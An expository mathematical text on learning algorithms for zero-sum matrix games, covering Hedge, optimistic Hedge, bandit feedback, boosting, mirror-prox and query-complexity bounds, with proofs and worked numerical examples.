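The positive learning rate η controls how strongly the player reacts to past payoffs. The column player uses the same formula with a minus sign in front of η, since their totals are costs. As η goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the leading action and Hedge turns into fictitious play. Arora, Hazan and Kale therefore describe Hedge as a soft version of fictitious play in their survey, *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*. Freund and Schapire derived their version from a prediction algorithm by Littlestone and Warmuth, and they note that Fudenberg and Levine had independently proposed an equivalent rule in a paper on "cautious fictitious play".

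Here are three rounds of the lopsided game from earlier, in which top pays 0.75 and 0 and bottom pays 0.25 and 1. Both players use Hedge with η = 1, a large rate that makes the changes easy to see:

| Round | Probability of top | Probability of left | Payoff of top, bottom | Cost of left, right | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500 |
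| 2 | 0.438 | 0.500 | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.469, 0.562 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.392, 0.608 | 0.439, 0.622 | 0.526 |
| Total | | | 1.142, 1.858 | 1.408, 1.685 | 1.542 |

After round 1, bottom is ahead by 0.25, so in round 2 the row player is $e^{0.25}$ = 1.28 times as likely to play bottom as top. The column player is indifferent at first and moves towards left only in round 3. Over the three rounds, the row player earns 1.542 and would have earned 1.858 by always playing bottom, so its regret is 1.858 − 1.542 = 0.316. The column player's regret is 1.542 − 1.408 = 0.134. The sum of the two regrets, divided by the 3 rounds, is 0.150. The average strategies, which put probability 0.438 on top and 0.508 on left, give the same number. The best reply to the column player's average strategy earns 0.619 and the row player's average strategy guarantees 0.469, a difference of 0.150.

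The gap has risen from 0.125 after the first round. Hedge limits how fast regret can accumulate, but it doesn't reduce the gap in every round.

### Why Hedge has low regret

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, $W_t = \sum_i \exp(\eta\, G_t(i))$, which starts at m because all totals are zero. Write $g_t = Ay_t$ for the row payoffs in round t. The sum of the weights grows by the factor

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_i x_t(i)\, e^{\eta g_t(i)} \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(\eta\, x_t^\top g_t + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big).$$

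The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. It holds because the logarithm of the middle expression, as a function of η, is zero at η = 0 and has slope $x_t^\top g_t$ there, which is the average payoff. Its second derivative at every η is the variance of a quantity between −1 and 1, so it is at most 1. The logarithm is therefore at most $\eta x_t^\top g_t + \eta^2/2$.

Multiplying the factors for all T rounds and taking logarithms gives an upper limit on $W_T$. A lower limit comes from the fact that $W_T$ is at least as large as the weight of any single row. Together,

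$$\eta \max_i G_T(i) \;\le\; \ln W_T \;\le\; \ln m + \eta \sum_t x_t^\top g_t + \frac{\eta^2 T}{2},$$

and rearranging gives

$$R^{\text{row}} \;\le\; \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

The term $\ln m/\eta$ is the regret from starting with no information and moving slowly, while $\eta T/2$ is the regret from overreacting to each round. The two are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln m / T}$, where the bound is $\sqrt{2T \ln m}$. A player who doesn't know $T$ in advance can guess the number of rounds and restart with twice the guess whenever play reaches it. This multiplies the bound by only a constant factor.

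The proof holds however the opponent plays. Some row always earns at least the value $v$ against the opponent's average strategy, so a Hedge player averages at least $v - \sqrt{2\ln m/T}$ per round, and more against an opponent who plays badly.

If both players have n actions and use Hedge, the gap of their averages is at most $2\sqrt{2 \ln n/T}$. This reaches ε when

$$T = \frac{8 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

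For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 8 × 6.908 × 10,000, or about 553,000 rounds, with a learning rate of ε/2 = 0.005. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so a million actions per side would only double the number of rounds. Robinson's bound for fictitious play has the number of actions in the exponent. One more decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many rounds. The 553,000 is a worst-case figure, so players who track the gap may be able to stop earlier.

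### Letting one player move second

The column player does not have to learn at all. Suppose the row player uses Hedge and, in each round, the column player sees the mixture $x_t$ before choosing and picks a best response to it. The column player then pays the lowest possible cost in every round, which can't add up to more than the cost of any fixed column:

$$\sum_t \min_j (x_t^\top A)_j \;\le\; \min_j \sum_t (x_t^\top A)_j .$$

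The column player's regret is therefore at most zero, and the gap is at most the row player's regret divided by T. The gap falls to ε within $2 \ln m/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or about 138,000 in the running example, a quarter of the number for two Hedge players. The number of matrix-vector queries is only halved, because each round takes two, one to find the best response to $x_t$ and another to find each row's payoff against that response.

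The bound doesn't depend on the number of columns n, so the column player can have an enormous set of actions, as long as a best-response oracle can search it. The oracle can also be imprecise, because replies within δ of the best add at most δ to the gap. Freund and Schapire also point out that the column player's average strategy uses at most T different columns, one for each round.

This argument fails if both players try to best respond at once, since they can't both move second. Suppose each player in the lopsided game best responds to the other's previous action. Starting from top and left, they play top and right, then bottom and right, then bottom and left, then return to the start. Each action comes up half the time, but the column player should play left two thirds of the time. The gap of the averages is 0.125 after every full cycle. The row player earns 0.5 per round on average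 and would have earned 0.625 by always playing bottom, so their regret grows in proportion to T. Best responding to the whole history instead of the last action is fictitious play, which converges, but possibly very slowly.

### Boosting as a zero-sum game

Boosting is a machine-learning method that combines many barely accurate classifiers into an accurate one. Freund and Schapire showed that it amounts to a game in which the row player uses Hedge to choose among N labelled training examples and the column player approximately best responds by choosing a classifier. The row player's payoff is 1 if the classifier gets the example wrong and −1 if it gets it right, so the row player looks for hard examples.

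The column player is a "weak learner", which means that for any weighting of the examples, it can find a classifier whose weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ, for some small γ > 0. Such a classifier gives the row player an expected payoff of at most −2γ, so the value of the game is also at most −2γ. By the minimax theorem, a single mixture of classifiers therefore keeps the payoff at or below −2γ on every example. On each example, at least 1/2 + γ of the mixture's weight is on classifiers that get it right, so a weighted vote makes no mistakes on the training set.

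Hedge finds such a vote. After each round, it raises the weights of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong and lowers the others. Let $h_t$ be the classifier from round t. The regret bound applies to every example i:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T A(i,h_t) \;\le\; -2\gamma T + \sqrt{2T \ln N}.$$

If T is larger than $\ln N/(2\gamma^2)$, the right-hand side is negative. More than half of the T classifiers then get example i right, and a simple majority vote is correct on all N examples. With 10,000 examples and classifiers that are right 60% of the time, 461 rounds are enough. Freund and Schapire's own formula, $4\ln N/\gamma^2$, gives about 3,700 because their analysis uses looser constants. Their AdaBoost, a more sophisticated version of the algorithm, doesn't require γ in advance. They leave the separate question of accuracy on new examples to standard statistical learning theory.

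The same game describes online prediction when the roles are reversed. The learner uses Hedge to weight the classifiers, and the environment supplies one example per round. Over T rounds, the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds the best classifier's by at most O(√(T log N)), where N is the number of classifiers.

### Learning from sampled payoffs

So far, players have seen what every action would have earned. In many settings, though, they see only the payoff of the action they took. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe this in *Gambling in a rigged casino* as the problem of a gambler who chooses among slot machines and never finds out what the other machines would have paid. Algorithms for this setting are called bandit algorithms, after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine.

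The bandit algorithm Exp3 applies Hedge to estimated payoffs. If the player draws action i with probability $x_t(i)$ and receives r, the estimate is $r/x_t(i)$ for action i and zero for every other action. These estimates are correct on average, because dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the player doesn't draw the action. But they are noisy. In Hedge's proof, the average squared payoff is at most 1 per round. With the estimates, each action can contribute up to $x_t(i) \cdot x_t(i) \cdot 1/x_t(i)^2 = 1$, so the total can be as large as m. The overreaction term then grows by a factor of m, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{mT \ln m}$.

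The gap therefore still falls like $T^{-1/2}$, but it grows much faster with the number of actions. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, give the rate as $\sqrt{(m+n)/T}$ up to logarithmic factors and note that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. The running example would take about 20 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

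The identity now applies to the expected average strategies, that is, their averages over many repetitions of the whole process. The average strategies in a single run fluctuate around these and can have a larger gap.

Players can learn faster in some games than in others. Ito and colleagues have both players use Tsallis-INF, an algorithm that replaces Hedge's exponential weights with a different formula. If the game has an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action, regret grows only like log T, and the gap falls like (log T)/T. Otherwise regret still has a √T term, but that term can depend on the number of actions that equilibrium strategies use instead of the total number. The constants are large when the other actions are only slightly worse, so these rates can take many rounds to appear.

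Seeing the opponent's actions also helps. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, studies how far a player's earnings fall short of the value when the player starts without knowing the payoff table. If the player sees only their own payoffs, a shortfall of order √T is unavoidable, even in two-by-two games. If they also see the opponent's actions, Zhang's algorithm keeps the expected shortfall to order (log T)² against any opponent, with a constant that depends on the game. It does this by repeatedly adjusting the strategy in response to those actions. Estimating the table and playing the equilibrium of the estimate can still leave a shortfall of order √T, because the same estimation error can reduce the player's earnings in many rounds. However, earning close to the value is a weaker goal than low regret and doesn't by itself make the average strategies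 close to equilibrium.

### Reading only part of the table

Sampling can also save work when the whole table is available. Grigoriadis and Khachiyan (1995) had each player draw one action from their current mixture and update their weights using only the opponent's drawn action. Each round then requires reading only one row and one column, or 2,000 of the million entries in the running example. Sampling adds noise to the payoff sums that cancelled in the regret identity, but the noise averages out at a rate of about 1/√T, so the number of rounds is still of order $\ln(m+n)/\varepsilon^2$.

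For a fixed accuracy, the total work grows like (m + n) log(m + n), while the table has mn entries, so the algorithm reads only a small share of a large enough table. By contrast, any deterministic algorithm has to examine a constant fraction of the table, even when all entries are 1 or −1 and ε is just below 1/2.

The saving depends heavily on ε. In the running example, the algorithm would take about 76,000 rounds, ignoring constants, and make about 150 million lookups in a table with only a million entries. The method starts to save work when each player has more than about 260,000 actions at ε = 0.01, or about 1,600 at ε = 0.1.

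### When is the square-root rate tight?

*Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) proves that no fixed learning rate lets Hedge improve on the square-root rate against a best-responding opponent. The proof uses two tiny games: Hedge does badly in one if its learning rate is high, and in the other if it is low.

Suppose the row player uses Hedge in the two-by-two identity matrix game, where a match earns 1. Hedge starts with equal probabilities, so the row player earns 1/2 in the first round. If the column player chose left, Hedge now slightly favours top, so the column player switches to right and the row player earns only $1/(1+e^\eta)$. The two rows' totals are then equal, and the pattern repeats. Playing either row in both rounds would have earned 1, so for small η the row player's regret after T rounds is about ηT/8.

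The other game has a single column, and the row player gets 1 for top and 0 for bottom. The row player should always play top, but Hedge starts by playing each row with probability 1/2 and moves towards top at a speed set by η. By the time it plays top almost all the time, its regret is about (ln 2)/η.

For two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the proof above gives an upper bound on regret of (ln 2)/η + ηT/8. The single-column game accounts for the first term and the identity matrix for the second, so the bound is nearly tight here. Regret grows much larger than √T in the identity matrix if the learning rate is much higher than 1/√T, and in the single-column game if it is much lower. Even at a rate of order 1/√T, the regret is of order √T in both games. If the column player always chooses left when indifferent, their regret is zero in both games, so the duality gap is of order 1/√T.

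The best responder in the identity matrix switches sides completely as soon as Hedge favors one side. An opponent who also uses Hedge changes its probabilities gradually and is easier to predict, so these two games don't rule out a faster rate when both players learn. The comparable lower bound that Tsuchiya cites for two Hedge players (Chen and Peng, 2020) is for games that are not zero-sum. Optimistic algorithms use the opponent's predictability by adding a guess of the next payoffs to the totals.

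## Can two learners playing each other beat the square-root rate?

Two players who both use Hedge are guaranteed a gap of at most order 1/√T. If each counts the latest payoffs twice, the guarantee improves to order 1/T. In the running example, they then need at most 2,864 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01, compared with about 553,000 for ordinary Hedge.

### Why another learner is easier to predict

Hedge's guarantee has to hold even if payoffs jump between −1 and 1 from one round to the next. An opponent who learns gradually can't cause such jumps. The row player's payoff vector in round t is $g_t = Ay_t$, and the entries of $A$ are at most 1 in size, so

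$$\max_i |g_t(i) - g_{t-1}(i)| \;\le\; \|y_t - y_{t-1}\|_1 ,$$

where the right-hand side adds up the absolute changes in the column player's probabilities. For a Hedge player with learning rate η, these changes total at most η per round. The Hedge players in the running example use a rate of 0.005, so no action's payoff changes by more than 0.005 between rounds. The latest payoff vector is therefore a very good guess of the next one.

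### Optimistic Hedge

Optimistic Hedge adds this guess to the running totals. The row player uses

$$x_t(i) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\eta\,\big(G_{t-1}(i) + g_{t-1}(i)\big)\Big), $$

where $G_{t-1}(i)$ is row i's running total, as in ordinary Hedge, and the guess in the first round is zero. The column player does the same with a minus sign in front of the learning rate. Optimistic fictitious play makes the same guess but puts all the probability on the leading action.

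In the lopsided game with η = 1, bottom earns the row player 0.25 more than top in round 1. The optimistic row player correctly predicts the same gap for round 2, so it lowers its probability of top from 0.5 to 0.378 in that round. Ordinary Hedge reaches 0.378 only in round 3.

The player doesn't need to store the whole history. Multiplying each weight by $\exp(\eta(2g_{t-1}(i) - g_{t-2}(i)))$ replaces the previous guess with the actual payoff and adds the new guess. Syrgkanis and colleagues show that the player can instead guess the average of the last H payoff vectors, although the bound on total regret is then H times as large.

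### A regret bound that depends on the guesses

The proof for ordinary Hedge followed the logarithm of the summed weights, and the same quantity works here. For any vector of totals $v$, Hedge's mixture is the $x$ that maximises

$$x^\top v + \frac{H(x)}{\eta}, \qquad H(x) = \sum_i x(i)\ln\frac{1}{x(i)} .$$

The entropy $H$ is zero for a single action and $\ln m$ for the uniform mixture, so it favors spreading probability across actions. The maximum equals $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_i e^{\eta v(i)}$. Any other mixture $x'$ falls short of this maximum by at least $\|x'-x\|_1^2/(2\eta)$, by Pinsker's inequality.

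Let $P_t$ be this maximum in round t, when $v = G_{t-1} + g_{t-1}$. At the start there are no payoffs, so $P_1 = \ln m/\eta$. After the last round we set the guess to zero, so $P_{T+1}$ is at least the best row's total. Between rounds t and t + 1, $v$ changes by $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. Since $x_{t+1}$ is one of the mixtures that $x_t$ beats in round t,

$$P_{t+1} - P_t \;\le\; x_{t+1}^\top(2g_t - g_{t-1}) - \frac{\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|_1^2}{2\eta} .$$

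The first term on the right can be split into three parts:

$$x_t^\top g_t \;+\; (x_{t+1}-x_t)^\top(g_t - g_{t-1}) \;+\; \big(x_{t+1}^\top g_t - x_t^\top g_{t-1}\big).$$

The first part is what the player earned. The last part cancels when we add up the rounds, because the guesses at both ends are zero. The middle part is at most $ab$, where $a$ is the largest error in the guess and $b = \|x_{t+1}-x_t\|_1$ is how far the player moves. Since $ab \le \eta a^2 + b^2/(4\eta)$, adding up all T rounds gives

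$$R^{\text{row}} \;\le\; \frac{\ln m}{\eta} \;+\; \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|g_t - g_{t-1}\|_\infty^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{4\eta}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|_1^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry and $g_0 = 0$. Syrgkanis and colleagues call an inequality of this form "regret bounded by variation in utilities". The middle term charges the player for bad guesses, and the last term lowers the bound when the player moves a lot. Ordinary Hedge corresponds to guessing zero in every round. The same argument then charges it for the size of the payoffs, which can be large even if they never change.

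### How the two players' terms cancel

The row player's guesses are wrong only to the extent that the column player moves. By the inequality at the start, we can replace $\|g_t-g_{t-1}\|_\infty$ with $\|y_t-y_{t-1}\|_1$ from round 2 onwards. The column player's bound has the same form, with the column player charged for the row player's movement. If the learning rates are η and η′, adding the two bounds gives

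$$R^{\text{row}}+R^{\text{col}} \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\ln n}{\eta'}+\eta+\eta' + \Big(\eta-\frac{1}{4\eta'}\Big)\sum_{t\ge2}\|y_t-y_{t-1}\|_1^2 + \Big(\eta'-\frac{1}{4\eta}\Big)\sum_{t\ge2}\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|_1^2 .$$

Neither bracket is positive as long as ηη′ ≤ 1/4, so both sums can be dropped. Each player's movement makes the other's guesses worse, but it lowers their own bound by at least as much. With both learning rates at 1/2,

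$$R^{\text{row}}+R^{\text{col}} \le 2\ln(mn)+1, \qquad \mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y) \le \frac{2\ln(mn)+1}{T}.$$

The bound on total regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds. For 1,000 actions per player it is 28.63, so the gap reaches 0.01 within 2,864 rounds. Each additional decimal place takes 10 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times under Hedge's guarantee. The learning rate is also 100 times larger than in the Hedge example. It doesn't depend on T, so the players don't have to decide in advance how long to play.

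The players can use different algorithms. Syrgkanis and colleagues prove that the cancellation works for any two algorithms that satisfy an inequality of this form with suitable constants.

### Each player's own regret

A bound on the sum doesn't by itself bound each player's regret, because one could be very negative while the other is large. But in a zero-sum game the sum is T times the gap, so it can't be negative. If the learning rates are a little below the limit, the brackets are strictly negative, and enough movement would push the sum below zero. This limits the total movement, and so the errors in each player's guesses. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) uses rates of about 0.29 and bounds each player's regret by 3√3 ln(mn) + 1/√3, which is about 72 in the running example, however long they play.

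This argument fails outside zero-sum games, where the sum of regrets can be negative. Syrgkanis and colleagues still bound total regret by a constant there, but their bound on each player's regret grows like $T^{1/4}$. *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) reduces this to order log T by varying the learning rate during play. Low regret still leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium in these games.

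The condition for cancellation limits only the product of the two learning rates, so the players can use different rates. This helps when one player has far more actions than the other. Suppose one player chooses among the 2¹⁰⁰ routes through a network with 100 successive forks, and the other chooses one of 10 places for a checkpoint. With both rates at 1/2, the bound on total regret is 144. If the players know each other's number of actions, Tsuchiya's formulas give a rate of about 2.6 for the route player and 0.095 for the checkpoint player, and the bound falls to 53. With these formulas, both the total regret and each player's own regret are of order √(log m log n) instead of log(mn). In the running example, where both players have 1,000 actions, the change makes almost no difference to the total.

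### Earlier routes to the same rate

Nemirovski's mirror-prox (2004) achieved the 1/T rate before optimistic Hedge, with a one-step lookahead. In each iteration, both players take a trial step from their current strategies and find the payoffs at the trial pair. They then go back to where they started and take the real step using those payoffs. The algorithm outputs the average of the trial strategies.

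For example, in one iteration of the lopsided game with Hedge updates and η = 1, both players start at half and half. The column player is indifferent at first, so only the row player moves in the trial step, from 0.5 to 0.438 on top. Against that mixture, the column player would lose 0.469 on average by playing left and 0.562 by playing right. In the real step, the column player responds to this anticipated mixture by moving to 0.523 on left, which ordinary Hedge doesn't reach until round 3.

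Mirror-prox also works for games that can't be written as payoff tables. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) explain in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* that it applies to any differentiable payoff that is concave in the maximising player's choice and convex in the minimising player's, as long as both choose from closed, bounded convex sets. For example, in the problem of separating two groups of points with a plane, one player can choose a direction in space and the other a weighting of the points. If the gradients change at most L times as fast as the strategies, the method needs on the order of ΓL/ε steps, where Γ measures the size of the strategy sets. For a payoff table, L is 1 and Γ is ln(mn).

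This speed depends on the payoff being smooth. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, show that if gradients change at most in proportion to the distance moved raised to a power α between 0 and 1, the gap falls like $T^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$. The rate is 1/T when α = 1 and slows to 1/√T when α = 0, because gradients can then jump and the previous one doesn't help predict the next.

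Nesterov's smoothing (2005) takes a different approach and treats each player's problem separately. The column player wants to minimise $\max_i (Ay)_i$, which has kinks wherever the best row changes. Nesterov replaces it with

$$\mu \ln \sum_i \exp\big((Ay)_i/\mu\big),$$

which has no kinks and exceeds the true maximum by at most μ ln m. With μ = ε/(2 ln m), the error is at most ε/2, but the slope can change at a rate of up to 1/μ. Ordinary gradient descent on such a function takes on the order of 1/(με) steps, which is no better than 1/ε². Accelerated gradient descent, which also uses momentum from earlier steps, takes only about the square root of that. Including the number of actions, the total is of order √(log m log n)/ε.

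Mirror-prox and smoothing are procedures for computing an equilibrium, not natural ways for two separate players to behave. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim (2011), in *Near-optimal no-regret algorithms for zero-sum games*, asked whether players could do as well if each saw only their own payoffs and knew neither the payoff table nor how many actions the opponent had. They also disallowed tricks such as hiding messages in the digits of the probabilities. Their algorithm, which adapts a related technique of Nesterov's, comes within logarithmic factors of 1/T, and they showed that no rule of this kind can improve on order 1/T.

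They asked whether a simpler algorithm existed, since theirs requires the two players to follow a complicated schedule. Rakhlin and Sridharan answered with optimistic mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes a close relative of optimistic Hedge. They also showed that mirror-prox belongs to this family. Mirror-prox guesses the next payoffs by making an extra query at the starting point of each iteration. An optimistic player instead reuses the payoffs from the last round, so every query is also a round of play.

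| Method | One iteration | Gap after T iterations, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror-prox | Trial step, then real step | log(mn)/T |
| Smoothing | Accelerated gradient step on one player's smoothed problem | √(log m log n)/T |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | One scheduled round of play | log(m+n) · (log T + log(m+n)^{3/2})/T |
| Optimistic Hedge | One round of play | log(mn)/T |

### If only one player is optimistic

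The cancellation depends on both players. When an optimistic Hedge row player with η = 1/2 faces a best-responding opponent in the two-by-two identity matrix game, the opponent again switches columns every round, so the row player's guess is always wrong. From round 2 onwards, the row player earns 0.269 and 0.378 in alternate rounds. That is 0.647 every two rounds, while either fixed row would have earned 1. The row player's regret therefore grows by about 0.18 per round, compared with 0.06 for ordinary Hedge at the same learning rate. The gap of the averages settles near 0.05.

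A smaller learning rate prevents this. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the guess can be off by as much as 2, while a guess of zero can be off by at most 1. The worst-case regret bound for optimistic Hedge with the best fixed rate is therefore $2\sqrt{2T\ln m}$, twice Hedge's. But a rate that small loses the fast convergence against another optimistic player, and a player may not know which kind of opponent they face.

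Syrgkanis and colleagues solve this by having the player track how much the payoffs have varied. The player starts with a constant learning rate and a limit on the sum of squared changes in the payoffs. When the sum exceeds the limit, the player doubles the limit and restarts, with a lower learning rate if necessary. Regret is then of order √T against any opponent, up to logarithmic factors. If both players follow this rule, their total regret still grows only logarithmically in T.

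Rakhlin and Sridharan's version adjusts the rate continuously, and its regret is of order

$$\log(mT)\,\Big(1+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|g_t-g_{t-1}\|_\infty^2}\Big).$$

An optimistic player gets a lower regret bound against any opponent whose strategy changes slowly, even one who isn't optimistic. An ordinary Hedge player with a learning rate of 1/√T changes the payoffs by at most about 1/√T per round, so the squared changes sum to around 1 over T rounds and the optimistic player's regret is of order log T. But the gap also includes the Hedge player's regret, and the general guarantee for that is still of order √T.

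Making these adaptive methods robust adds logarithmic factors to their bounds. *Let's be Honest* (2018) removes these factors from both the gap and the worst-case regret by using a simple signalling scheme to combine a method for cooperative opponents with one for adversaries.

### How low can total regret go?

The constant in the bound is the best possible for optimistic Hedge. Tsuchiya's 2025 paper uses a game in which each player has one action that beats all their others by Δ, whatever the opponent does. Each round multiplies the relative weight of the other actions by $e^{-\eta\Delta}$, so the best action takes about ln m/(ηΔ) rounds to gain most of the weight. The player loses about Δ in each of those rounds, so the regret is about ln m/η for any small Δ. With both learning rates at 1/2, the two regrets add up to 2 ln(mn), which matches the upper bound except for the 1.

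Fictitious play would find the best action in this game after a single round, so the example doesn't generalize to other algorithms. In November 2026, Tsuchiya proved a lower bound for every pair of deterministic learning rules, even if each player also sees the opponent's strategies and payoffs. Tsuchiya builds the payoff table while the algorithms play, so that each round reveals as little as possible. The final construction was obtained with the help of the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

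The table starts with all zeros. After the players choose $x_t$ and $y_t$, but before they see any payoffs, the construction adds a correction:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \tfrac13\,(u_t-u_{t-1})\,v_t^\top .$$

The correction has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the same vector $v_t$. The vector $u_0$ is all ones. Every later $u_t$ averages to zero under each of the row player's mixtures so far, and every $v_t$ averages to zero under each of the column player's. Later corrections therefore never change the payoffs the players have already seen.

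Here is a small case with four actions each. Both players start with the uniform mixture, and the construction picks $u_1 = v_1 = (1,1,-1,-1)$. The row player sees a payoff of 0 for every row and learns nothing. The column player sees that the first two columns cost −1/3 and the other two cost 1/3. Suppose the row player stays uniform in round 2 while the column player mixes equally between the first two columns. The construction then picks $u_2 = v_2 = (1,-1,0,0)$. The tables after the two rounds are

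$$A_1=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\-2&-2&2&2\\-2&-2&2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\-2&2&0&0\\-1&-3&2&2\\-1&-3&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both tables give the same payoffs in round 1, so deterministic players would have made the same choices if the table had been $A_2$ from the start. In $A_2$, the first row earns 0 against every column, while the row player's uniform mixture earns −1/3 against the first column, so total regret has grown by 1/3 in each round. The equilibrium is the first row against the first column, which requires no mixing. The players have regret because they haven't had enough information to tell the best action from the others.

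The construction can run for only a limited number of rounds, because it needs a row whose entry in $u_t$ has been 1 in every round and a column whose entry in $v_t$ has been 1 in every round. Since $u_t$ has to average to zero under the player's mixtures, only about half of the remaining candidates are certain to still qualify after each round. The construction lasts for k rounds if both players have at least $k2^k+1$ actions, and total regret is then at least k/3. With equal numbers of actions, this lower bound matches optimistic Hedge's log(mn) bound up to a constant factor.

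In the running example, k can be 7, because 7 × 2⁷ + 1 = 897. Total regret is then at least 7/3 in the worst case, so no deterministic pair of learning rules can guarantee that its average strategies reach a gap of 0.01 in fewer than 234 rounds. Optimistic Hedge is guaranteed to reach that gap within 2,864 rounds. The lower limit doesn't apply to algorithms that can output something other than the average of their play.

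When the players have different numbers of actions, m and n with n smaller, Tsuchiya proves a lower bound of order √(log m log n). This matches what optimistic Hedge achieves when the players know each other's number of actions. This version of the construction replaces the single surviving column with a mixture of columns, reweighted every round. The bound requires log m to be at most $n^\alpha$ for some fixed α below 1, so n can still be far smaller than m.

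A condition like this is necessary, because the bound fails when one player has only two actions. Suppose the column player plays left in round 1 and right in round 2. The row player's payoffs in those rounds are the two columns of the table, so together they reveal the whole game. If both players see these payoffs, they can compute an equilibrium and play it from round 3 onwards. Neither player's regret exceeds 4, however many actions the row player has. With 1,000 columns, the same plan would take 1,000 rounds of exploration, and regret could reach 2,000.

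Whether randomised algorithms can do better is an open question. The construction responds to the strategies the players choose. If those depend on private coin flips, each outcome leads to a different table, and the argument no longer produces a single game that is hard on average.

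## How few queries can any method get by with?

Two deterministic learning rules can't guarantee that the gap of their average strategies falls faster than order 1/T. A method that only has to compute an equilibrium doesn't face this limit, because only its final answer counts. The number of requests it needs depends on what each request returns:

| What the method can ask for | Requests needed in the worst case |
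|---|---|
| Every action's expected payoff, for both players | $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ |
| One player's best responses, from which the method builds that player's strategy | $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Best responses only, for two players with N actions each | $\sqrt N$, even at a fixed accuracy |

These counts ignore constant factors, and the first and last also ignore logarithms. They apply to sufficiently large tables.

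### Matrix-vector queries

Mirror-prox, smoothing and optimistic Hedge all need on the order of 1/ε matrix-vector queries, and for two decades nobody found a method that needed fewer. Karmarkar and colleagues lowered the exponent of 1/ε from 1 to 8/9 in 2025 and to 2/3 in 2026.

| Method | Queries | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Mirror-prox, smoothing, optimistic Hedge | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
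| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025 | $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ | 60 | 3,600 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2026 | $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ | 22 | 460 |

These numbers again leave out constants and logarithms, which matter at moderate accuracy. Including them raises optimistic Hedge's guarantee in the running example from 100 rounds to 2,864. Reading the whole table one column at a time takes only 1,000 queries, and the players can then solve the game exactly. No method can do much better for an exact equilibrium, because *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues, 2023) proves that some K-by-K tables require at least K/2 − 1 queries, which is 499 here.

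The 1/T floor on self-play doesn't rule out an improvement on 1/ε, though it made one look unlikely. The floor applies to the average of everything played, including the early attempts. Suppose a method finds a pair with gap ε/2 after N queries and plays that pair from then on. Each earlier pair can add up to 2 to the total regret, so after T rounds the gap of the average can be as large as 2N/T + ε/2. It can take 4N/ε rounds to bring this down to ε, even though the method had a good enough pair after N. The new methods instead return an average of selected pairs, leaving out most of their queries.

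Solving a matrix game may take fewer gradient queries than the roughly 1/ε needed to minimise an arbitrary function as sharply curved as Nesterov's smoothed payoff. The same table $A$ determines every answer in a matrix game, so a method can use what it learns about $A$ from each query later.

### How the faster algorithm works

The algorithm has an outer loop that replaces the game with a sequence of easier ones. From the current pair $(x_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$, it moves to the equilibrium of the game with payoff

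$$x^\top A y \;-\; \alpha_t D(x, x_{t-1}) \;+\; \alpha_t D(y, y_{t-1}), \qquad D(p,q) = \sum_i p(i) \ln \frac{p(i)}{q(i)} .$$

The relative entropy $D$ is zero when two strategies are equal and positive otherwise, so both players pay a penalty for moving away from their current strategies. The number $\alpha_t$ sets the size of the penalty. Let $D_t$ be the sum of the two relative entropies in step t. If both players start from uniform mixtures and the algorithm returns the average of the pairs with weights proportional to $1/\alpha_t$, then

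$$\mathrm{gap} \;\le\; \frac{\ln(mn) - \sum_t D_t}{\sum_t 1/\alpha_t} .$$

With a smaller penalty, each step reduces this bound by more, but the penalised game is harder to solve. If the penalty is always β, about β/ε steps are enough, and mirror-prox solves each penalised game with about 1/β queries, so the total is again about 1/ε queries for any β.

The next stage is to search for a better penalty $\alpha_t$ in each step. Since the gap can't be negative, the $D_t$ sum to at most ln(mn), so few moves can be large. The algorithm allows $\alpha_t$ to exceed β only when the move is large enough that $D_t \ge \alpha_t^2$. The squares of these larger penalties therefore sum to at most ln(mn). If there are K such steps, the sum of $1/\alpha_t$ is smallest when all K penalties are equal, so it is at least $K^{3/2}/\sqrt{\ln(mn)}$. The gap then falls to ε once K is about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}\ln(mn)$.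 Including the steps with penalty β, the outer loop takes about $\beta/\varepsilon + \varepsilon^{-2/3}$ steps, up to logarithms.

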